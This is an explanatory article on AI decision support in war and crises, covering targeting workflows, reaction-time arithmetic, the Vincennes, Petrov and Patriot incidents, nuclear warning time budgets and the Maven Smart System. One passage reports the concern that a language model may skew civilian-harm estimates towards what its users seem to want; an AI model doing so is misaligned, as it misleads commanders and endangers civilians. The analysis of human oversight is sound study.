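# AI decision support in war and international crises: reaction time, risk assessment and human oversight

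## What AI decision support does, and where it saves time

An AI decision support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to filter information, make predictions or recommend options for a person who formally makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to search drone footage, propose targets, plan supply runs and estimate what an opponent will do next. Most of the debate about these systems concerns how much the decision-maker can still check and how the time saved is used.

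AI decision support has no single accepted definition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) classifies systems by their output. Some describe (they flag a vehicle in an image), some predict (they forecast a troop movement) and some recommend (they nominate a target or a course of action), and one product can do all three. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) instead lists six functions: taking in data, generating information for a particular user, letting users build their own displays, automating the steps that carry out a decision, sharing the picture with others, and connecting directly to existing military systems. Much of this goes beyond advice. For example, software that formats and sends a fire order after a commander approves it does clerical work, and some of the largest time savings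 projected in *Beyond Targeting* come from this kind of work.

The word "support" also assumes that the software helps people make decisions. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, keep the term because it is widely used, but they point out that the software sometimes weakens the human role instead.

Computers have helped with military planning for decades. DART, a scheduling tool that the US military introduced in 1991, helped planners move troops and supplies for the Gulf War. Many older tools followed fixed rules and gave the same output for the same input. Current systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, which lets them handle messier inputs but makes their failures harder to foresee.

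### The line to autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the Pentagon's full definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, does so "without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator watches and could override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the two therefore differ in who judges what is a target. These definitions are American, and the Congressional Research Service notes that states have not agreed on one for international use.

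A decision support system leaves the attack to a person. If it mistakes a civilian for a combatant, harm follows only if a person accepts the output and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake attacks the civilian unless something intervenes. Blanchard and Bruun base their comparison on this difference, then show how easily it blurs. The Patriot air defence missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the target by itself, so it can change from one category to the other within a minute. Even without a change of mode, a support system effectively becomes an autonomous weapon if its operator approves every recommendation without reading it.

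### One report, from sensor to strike

Targeting doctrine describes a cycle that runs from setting aims through finding, checking, approving and striking a target to assessing the result. Militaries can use decision support at almost any step. Suppose a drone over a supply road films a long truck parked beside a warehouse.

The first step is to collect data from the drone's camera, a receiver that picks up nearby phone signals and a satellite pass from that morning. This step doesn't require AI, but its flaws affect every later step. Cloud may hide half the truck, the enemy may have parked a decoy there, or someone may be feeding false signals to the receiver.

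The next step is detection. A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort images into categories. It processes the footage and marks the truck as a probable missile launcher, with a confidence score of, say, 0.91. This saves an analyst hours of watching. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the classic ways a classifier fails, such as when a model trained on European or winter scenes has to find tanks in a desert, or one trained on sharp images gets only blurred ones. Classifiers can also give wrong answers with high confidence, so a score of 0.91 does not mean a 91 per cent chance unless someone has compared past scores with what the objects turned out to be.

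Rarity makes the problem worse. If 50 of the 10,000 trucks in a region are launchers, and the classifier finds all 50 but mislabels one ordinary truck in a hundred, it will mark about 150 trucks, and two thirds of those will be harmless. (The figures are invented, but the effect is general: the lower the base rate, meaning the share of real launchers among all trucks, the more of the alarms are false.)

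A data-fusion platform then combines the sighting with the force's other information about the same place and time, including the phone signal, the positions of friendly troops and an intelligence file on the warehouse. A language model may help by condensing intercepted messages and field reports into a paragraph. Errors at this stage mostly come from linking information incorrectly. For example, the phone may belong to a passing driver, the file may list an army depot although a food distributor moved in last year, or two reports that look independent may come from the same informant. Language models can also present false information confidently and fabricate a justification for it, a fault highlighted in *AI for Military Decision-Making* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

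Ranking puts the truck on a list with other candidates in order of importance. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as important, and a badly chosen measure distorts the order. The policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) gives the example of a system that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. If staff only look at the top twenty entries, they will also never notice a mistake that pushes an urgent target down to number 60.

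At the recommendation step, the software pairs the target with a weapon and estimates the harm to civilians nearby. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a case in which new intelligence shows the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead, and the system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The officers must then weigh the chance of escape against the extra danger to civilians, using an estimate they did not calculate. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a language model may skew such an estimate towards what its users seem to want. Researchers have seen this tendency in experiments with advanced models, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider it only plausible in military use. Predictions of what an enemy commander will do are also less reliable than predictions of blast effects, which follow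 physical laws, because nobody has an accurate model of the commander's behaviour. According to CSET, no software can remove that kind of uncertainty.

A person then reviews the system's recommendation. Human oversight means that this person can actually understand, check, change or refuse it, which depends on what is on the screen. A reviewer who sees a cropped image, a score and a summary can judge whether they are consistent, but needs the underlying material, and time to read it, to find out whether a warehouse is still a depot. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement.

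Reviewers may rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a form of it in which staff stop cross-checking because they assume the system has already cross-checked everything. Reviewers may also reject good advice from a machine, perhaps because they once saw it fail, which is called algorithm aversion. Remedies for one problem can worsen the other. For example, a warning about false alarms may stop a reviewer from trusting correct ones.

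A commander, often with a legal adviser, decides whether to approve an attack, and three principles of the law of armed conflict govern that decision. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. A classifier's output can help a commander apply distinction, and a blast estimate can help with proportionality, but whether harm is "excessive" is a value judgement, and how far a commander may rely on software to make it is still disputed.

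In the last stage, action, software can pass the target data straight to the firing unit once a person approves, as the US Army's Maven Smart System does for artillery. This removes retyping errors, but it doesn't correct a wrong coordinate and delivers it to the unit sooner. People made grave targeting errors long before this software existed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, so it is fair to compare the software with human staff who also make mistakes.

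### Where the minutes go

Reaction time is the time from the arrival of information to the decision or action based on it. It has four parts: machine processing (everything up to the recommendation), human review, authorisation and execution. AI directly shortens machine processing. It shortens the other three parts only where paperwork takes up the time or where people spend less time on each case.

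In a hypothetical example, an analyst takes 30 minutes to find one candidate target by searching footage by hand. A reviewer then takes 10 minutes to check it, a commander 5 to approve it and a gun battery 15 to engage it, for a total of one hour. If software does the search in one minute, the total falls to 31 minutes. Making the search thirty times faster therefore makes the whole process slightly less than twice as fast.

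That calculation is for a single target. When candidates arrive continuously, speeding up one step moves the delay to a later one. The analyst used to produce two candidates an hour, which took the reviewer 20 minutes to check. The software produces 60 an hour, but the reviewer can check only six. The other 54 join the queue, and after an eight-hour shift 432 are waiting, which would take the reviewer 72 hours to check. With nine more reviewers, all 60 would be checked, but the commander can approve only twelve an hour. If each approval took one minute, the battery would become the limit, at four targets an hour.

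Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the same in the US Army. They argue that Maven sped up artillery targeting so much that guns will run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too, and that planners still arrange resupply largely through spreadsheets, calls and chat messages. They infer the risk of a shortage from how the process works and do not report a measured one.

The other case is the planning of air strikes. US doctrine sets a timetable of 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of flying, a figure that goes back to the Vietnam War. The timetable shows how those hours are divided, but it does not separate machine time from human time.

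| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Saving that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco project |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | 72 to 60 | No estimate |
| Developing and listing targets | 60 to 36 | Significant, but without a figure |
| Matching targets with weapons, aircraft and crews | 48 to 18 | Scheduling falls from 12–18 hours to a few |
| Writing and sending the orders | 18 to 12 | Only review and approval time remains |

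The middle stages overlap, and the finished orders go out 12 hours before the first aircraft fly. The savings are projections for a system that does not yet exist. Much of the time it could save is now spent asking people for information. To assign a certain missile, a planner must know which pilots are currently qualified to fire it, and may have to call a squadron to find out because the information is in its own files. Faster algorithms don't help until the squadron shares those files. A separate process handles urgent targets in less than 72 hours, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two authors repeatedly saw General Tommy Franks get frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit targets that had just become priorities.

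### The case for speed, and two expectations

A theory from the 1970s supports Franks's impatience. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described combat as a loop of four activities: observe, orient, decide, act. The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) traces the idea to dogfights, where the pilot who gets through the loop faster gains a decisive advantage. Military writers now apply it to whole headquarters. In Nadibaidze and colleagues' version, AI gathers and analyses data in the observe and orient phases and recommends a course of action in the decide phase, so that the force can act before its adversary, which officials call "decision advantage".

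The argument for speed is strongest when time is short, as in a dogfight. A mobile launcher may be gone within the hour, and an incoming missile leaves only minutes to respond. A headquarters building will still be there tomorrow, so an extra half hour of checking usually does the attacker little harm. The loop also depends on more than speed. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, describe the advantage as going through the steps "more skillfully and rapidly" than the adversary, listing skill first. Johnson, in a critique of automating the loop, returns to Boyd's emphasis on orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they see through perception, emotion and rules of thumb. A force that speeds up observation and action but leaves less time for orientation may misread events sooner.

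One of two expectations about the time AI saves is that people will have longer to think. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect this in air planning, where software would take over the tedious work and leave staff free for judgement. In the invented example, if the force kept to two targets an hour and one hour per target, review could grow from 10 minutes to 39, and the analyst who used to search footage would help with it.

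The other expectation is that the force will use the saved time to act more often and faster. This shortens the time people have to plan, check and approve, which is called decision compression. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed allows more attacks in quick succession, before better information about a target arrives or anyone discovers that civilians are present. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, though optimistic, warn that leaders who see how quickly the software works may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements need. In the example, a lone reviewer who has to keep up with 60 candidates an hour gets one minute for each.

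Strike counts alone cannot show which expectation holds in a real war, because they don't measure how long people spend reviewing each target. A headquarters with ten reviewers can process sixty targets an hour and still review each for ten minutes, while one that processes only two an hour may review neither.

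## Missile warning and air defence: decisions made in minutes

Crews who defend against missiles and aircraft cannot extend the time they have to decide, so the case for fast machines is strongest here. Armed forces have also used automation in this field for longer than in almost any other, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of the resulting mistakes minute by minute.

The systems in the incidents below, from 1983, 1988 and 2003, followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. They still did much of what AI decision support does now, reducing a mass of sensor signals to a few symbols and numbers that a person had to act on.

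### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite network Oko, which watched for American missile launches, signalled one. Within minutes it signalled four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He had no authority to launch anything himself.

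A missile from the American interior needs about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union. Petrov had only the first few of those minutes, because the longer he took, the less time the leadership had to respond. He also had reasons to believe the alarm. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), President Reagan had announced a missile shield that spring, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before the alarm, killing 269 people. The Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation.

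The display rated the launch warning as highly reliable, but Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved hundreds of missiles rather than five, and that he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles once they rose above the horizon, detected nothing. Investigators traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds along the satellites' line of sight.

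Petrov's reasoning was the faster check, but it depended on who was on duty, and he later put his odds of being right at about even. The radar check would have worked for any officer, but it needed more of the missiles' half-hour flight time. The radars used a different kind of signal, so sunlight could not register as a rocket.

People well above Petrov would have had to decide on a launch that night, probably after radar data had come in, and most of what the public knows about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. Scharre's claim that the world "almost ended" therefore goes further than the evidence.

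### Iran Air Flight 655

The evidence on the second case is much better. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded its data on tape, so the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the data with what the crew remembered.

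The airliner left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. The Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers learned that the aircraft might be a threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided, and during that time he focused mostly on the gunboats. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

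| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 feet | An operator has labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
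| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Reports that the aircraft is descending soon follow |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 feet | Two missiles leave the ship |

Some accounts say that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. One of them, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), states that the system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and uses the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do.

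The Navy inquiry into the 1988 downing of Iran Air Flight 655 found that the Aegis system could not identify aircraft types and that its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that identification remained a matter for human judgement. The system held a track with a position, a speed, a steadily rising altitude and a transponder code.

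A transponder is a radio on an aircraft that answers an electronic query with a code, as part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Flight 655 answered throughout in Mode III with the code 6760. Airliners use Mode III, but military aircraft can use it too, and American ships had seen Iranian military aircraft do so. The code was therefore consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. Aegis held correct data from which a person might have inferred that the aircraft was an airliner, but it never displayed that conclusion.

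#### Where "F-14" came from

The crew's identification began with a separate instrument, a readout that picked up transponder replies from a chosen distance. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner near Bandar Abbas, the readout was set to that location and did not follow the aircraft. He left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the instrument was still set to the airfield as the airliner flew towards the ship.

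It then picked up a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The inquiry concluded that the signal could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The weather that day bent radio waves along the sea surface, which would have allowed a signal from the ground to reach the ship. The main Aegis data never contained a Mode II reply from Flight 655.

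The supervisor announced the reading over the internal voice circuit. Another crew member then labelled the contact "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain. Aegis was now displaying the crew's own mistaken identification, and an officer looking at the screen could easily have taken it for independent support.

After the announcement, another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and got only the Mode III reply. This was the right check and it gave the right answer, but nobody withdrew the label. A different officer stood up and told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

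#### The descent that never happened

In the last minute, several people in the control room believed the aircraft was diving at the ship, although it was still climbing. The coordinator reported falling altitude over the voice circuit, more and more urgently, and by some accounts he was shouting at the end.

The large screen could not show altitude, so an operator had to read it as a number on a smaller console display and compare it with earlier readings to see whether the aircraft was rising. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or might have confused the two figures himself. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already expects. Memories also shifted, with several of the crew remembering an altitude of around 7,800 feet, which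 the aircraft passed through only 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on a display in front of him, but he passed on the report of a descent without looking. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Crist singled him out for censure over this, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's recommendation.

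The radio warnings failed as well. The ship sent some on a military distress frequency, addressed to an "Iranian F-14", and others on the international civil distress frequency. The investigators thought the airline pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the civil frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He considered its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and past experience. At least one of his crew thought it was a regular civil flight. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the crew of the Vincennes, because the aircraft wasn't flying straight at the Sides and the Sides wasn't fighting gunboats.

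#### Would the right data have changed the decision?

The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on the data in his combat system. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that either error mattered much, because without the F-14 label the contact would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile", and an attacker could have used a civil code or flown in a civil air corridor.

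Crowe had a stake in the matter because Fogarty's findings contradicted three claims he had first made to the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had said that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual air corridor. Rogers's own conduct also provides some evidence that information could change his decisions. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the aircraft was giving off none of the radar emissions he expected from an attacking fighter. A correct report that it was still climbing might have made him hold off again, although at that distance he had little time left to wait.

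The crew trusted one stray reading too much, then trusted each other's spoken reports over the numbers on their own consoles, so this was not simply automation bias. It was not algorithm aversion in the ordinary sense either, because the crew received no machine advice that the aircraft was civilian.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot system misclassified two allied aircraft, and Patriot units shot them down, killing three airmen.

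The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and received no answer. They had about one minute to decide. Believing they were under attack, they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

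The software had classified the track by its flight path and its lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had written them to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met the criteria when it began its descent towards the runway.

The IFF query should have revealed the mistake, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit. The aircraft also had an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to other units' information about the airspace.

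According to the Ministry of Defence, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. However, the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The US and British governments described the cause differently. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's finding that the transponder failure led to the misidentification, and that the crew had followed the rules and were not negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules themselves, the training and the classification criteria among the causes. The British explanation is more useful because transponder failures are ordinary events that an air defence system has to be able to handle.

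#### A second look that wasn't

After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado in 2003, commanders wanted a person to check again before a unit fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), crews kept the units in automatic mode while setting the launchers to standby. The system could then track and select targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for over 35 years and led the Army's study of how its crews had used the automation.

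In early April, electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile track appear on the screen. To prepare for a possible engagement, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order also allowed them to fire, and the first available launcher destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

The director therefore never made a separate decision to shoot. The safeguard had put him in the sequence, but he did not know, or did not remember, what his order would do. He thought it was preparatory, but once he gave it, his time for review was over and he could only have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley thought this unfair, since the evidence against the track looked clear only afterwards.

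Hawley traces the problem to the automatic mode's control logic, which its designers adapted from Safeguard, an American system built to stop warheads in the opening salvo of a nuclear war. In such a war, there would have been little reason to worry about hitting friendly aircraft. But Patriot worked in crowded airspace, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision once it was under way. Yet Hawley accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control every step.

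The general responsible for air defence training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." This remains one of the hardest questions for any warning system, because nobody can pay close attention all day to a screen that is almost always right.

#### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot also did its main job of intercepting ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it protected. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

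The two mistaken engagements amount to only about one per 20,000 sorties, but there were just eleven engagements in total, so nearly one in five hit a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control and improving both IFF and the links between air defence units.

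### The time budget of a nuclear warning

A head of government faces the same kind of decision after a nuclear warning, with far more at stake. Some nuclear states keep the option of launching their own missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. To use that option, a leader must decide within the incoming missile's flight time, minus the time needed to detect and confirm the attack, confer with advisers, and transmit and execute the order.

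The figures below are round numbers for illustration. Real times depend on the country, the weapon and the launch point, and much of the detail is secret.

| Step | Missile from another continent (minutes) | Missile from a nearby submarine (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 12 |
| Satellite detection and first report | 2 | 2 |
| Confirmation by ground radar | 8 | 3 |
| Reaching and briefing the leader | 4 | 4 |
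| Sending the order and launching | 6 | 6 |
| Left for the decision | 10 | None: 3 minutes short |

In the submarine case, a leader who insists on every step cannot launch in time. Staff can overlap the steps, for example by calling the leader before the radar data arrive. This saves minutes, but the leader then starts deliberating on an unconfirmed warning.

The few minutes available for a decision constrain only leaders who intend to launch before impact. A state whose missile submarines can survive a first strike can wait to see whether the warheads arrive and still retaliate. Its leader may still feel pressure to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed, but that pressure comes from the state's choice of strategy, and changing the strategy could give the leader more time than any improvement in software.

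The Vincennes had a similar but smaller time budget. Almost half of the seven minutes had passed before the captain knew of a possible threat, and the gunboats occupied him for most of the rest. Crowe observed that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives a crew extra time, but could do little for a ship so close to an airfield.

### Could AI give leaders more usable minutes?

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning argue that software could compare satellite, radar and intelligence data as they arrive and tell real attacks from false alarms sooner. They say this would give the leader more time to decide and a better account of what was happening. According to Kahn and colleagues, armed forces are already bringing algorithms into nuclear command and control, among other areas.

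The time this saves depends on how the minutes are spent. In the illustrative budget, most of the eight minutes of confirmation might be spent waiting for the missile to rise above the radar's horizon. If analysts need one of the eight to interpret the radar data, software that does so instantly gives the leader eleven minutes instead of ten. The software may save more time in the conference by preparing the briefing while staff are still reaching the participants. A larger gain would require another sensor that could detect the missile earlier.

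The Vincennes is the best evidence for supporters of decision support. The correct altitude was already in the computers and on consoles a few feet from the captain. Simple alerts that the contact was still climbing and that the Mode II signal did not belong to it would have contradicted the crew's two main errors within seconds. These alerts would not have required sophisticated AI. Fogarty's recommendations included putting altitude on the large screen and making the IFF readout follow the selected contact.

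Better software might also have matched the aircraft to the delayed flight. The crew had the civil timetable, and the identification supervisor looked at it when the contact appeared. The other clues might still have been hard to interpret, even with better software. Speed would have done little to distinguish an airliner from a fighter, because an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and an Iranian F-14 on patrol flew at 350 to 400.

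The Patriot case supports a narrower version of the argument. Classification criteria fitted to Iraqi weapons, and a shared picture of the airspace, would have made the Tornado easier to recognise. A faster decision would not have helped. The crew needed a system that flagged the track as doubtful and likely to look different in a few seconds.

In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, AI could have helped only if it had data from a source other than the satellite. A classifier using the same satellite data might also have mistaken reflected sunlight for missile launches, particularly if its training examples contained no sunlight reflected at that angle. Developers have many recordings of normal conditions but none of a real nuclear attack, so they would have to train and test such a system partly on simulations. Real attacks are also so rare that, by Bayes' rule, most alarms from even a very accurate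 detector would be false.

A different kind of evidence provides the best confirmation of a missile warning. Two AI models that agree about the same satellite image provide less confirmation than a radar that can detect the missile itself. If officials save a few minutes by relying on faster satellite analysis instead of waiting for radar, they lose the check that would have shown the 1983 alarm to be false even without Petrov's judgement.

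### Could AI push leaders to act sooner?

Critics argue that opaque alerts, deception and fear of a faster opponent would use up the extra minutes AI could provide, or make leaders unwilling to use them.

Opacity clearly contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile, which did not show how loosely the track fitted the definition. A reviewer could have asked why the software had classified the track as a missile, but there was only a minute to answer, and the Army had taught its crews not to ask. A modern model with millions of learned parameters would be harder to question than Patriot's written rules. Petrov doubted Oko partly because he knew about some of its faults. An officer who knows only that a model has performed well in tests has less basis for judging its output.

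Good performance can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors now tend to look plausible rather than obviously wrong. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A nuclear warning system that has been right every day for twenty years is an extremely consistent aid. Hawley saw the same effect on a smaller scale after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army's pride in Patriot led to unwarranted trust in its automatic mode.

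Deception, or spoofing, means feeding false signals to a sensor or its software. The errors in these incidents were accidental, but they resembled the effects of spoofing: sunlight was mistaken for rocket exhaust, a signal from an airfield was attributed to an airliner, and interference was mistaken for a missile. An opponent who understood a warning model could try to cause such errors on purpose or hide a real attack from it.

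The possibility of deception also does harm by making reassuring evidence less persuasive. Flight 655 was sending a civil code inside a civil air corridor, but Crowe's review dismissed both facts because an attacker might do the same. A leader who suspects an opponent can fool the warning system may likewise discount an "all clear". AI would help only if it could show why the reassuring signal was hard to fake.

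The hardest argument to test is that a side will shorten its own checks if it believes its adversary can detect, decide and strike faster, for fear of being struck before it finishes them. Kahn and colleagues describe a more general version, in which pressure to keep up on an automated battlefield could lead officers to delegate decisions to systems they know make mistakes.

Similarly, after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the US military told its commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Fogarty listed the memory of the Stark among the factors in Rogers's decision to fire from the Vincennes. In 1983 the Soviet alert gave Petrov's superiors reason to expect an attack, but he still held back. In both cases people feared an opponent's missiles and intentions rather than its software, so the cases show that fear can lower the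 threshold for firing, but not that AI would increase that fear.

On this evidence, AI is better used to look for contradictions between sensors, show them to the people deciding, and mark which facts are still missing. Using it to reach faster verdicts from the same data is riskier, because people may treat a classification as a confirmation. Governments can buy either kind of system and still keep their pledges of human control over nuclear weapons. The Patriot director formally had control, but he released a missile while trying to prepare for a decision.

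## The Maven Smart System in the US military

Most targeting staffs have hours or days to decide, unlike air defence crews, who have minutes. By the 2010s, their main difficulty was that drones and satellites recorded far more than analysts could watch. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an executive at the commercial satellite company Maxar who estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

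In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to have software do the first review of imagery. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran it. By December 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in joining and analysing data, became the main industrial partner.

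### From labelled images to a targeting platform

Cukor wanted to connect intelligence work directly to operations. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the project shifted from intelligence analysis to the artillery of the XVIII Airborne Corps, which commands forces the Army sends abroad at short notice. The shift caused friction, partly because the intelligence community had other plans for the money.

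The Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. One of its generals explained in MeriTalk (2024) that the aim at first was simply to find possible targets in images of a wide area and pass them digitally to a unit that could fire. The first trial, in August 2020, did not go well. Engineers then worked beside the soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles, with at least 21 companies contributing. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven was central to the Corps's targeting.

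Much of the gain came from putting everything in one place. Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures are a recollection rather than a measurement, but others describe the same problem. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) gives the number of systems that Maven replaced as "six, eight, ten".

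The software then spread quickly. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that a five-year contract in May 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and 50,000 in January 2026. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a formal programme with its own place in the budget. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* puts the ceiling of Palantir's contract at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

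Not all of these people choose targets. The Marine Corps, which opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, also uses it to file routine situation reports (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The user count therefore shows how widely the platform has spread but gives little indication of how many targeting decisions depend on it.

### What the public record supports

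Descriptions of Maven mix things that outsiders have watched with things that only Palantir or an unnamed official has described. The table separates them.

| Function | How the public knows of it |
|---|---|
| Marks possible targets in drone and satellite images | Pentagon demonstrations, and research by Probasco, whose team attended an exercise |
| Shows sensor data, friendly forces and targets on one map | The same sources, and statements by officials |
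| Compares weapons for a chosen target by time to strike, distance and fuel | Pentagon demonstrations |
| Sends an approved fire order to an artillery unit | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who studied the Corps's use of Maven |
| Answers questions about uploaded documents and lets staff build AI assistants | Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed |
| Finds patterns in thousands of detections and helps interpret an enemy's intent | An interview with Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief |

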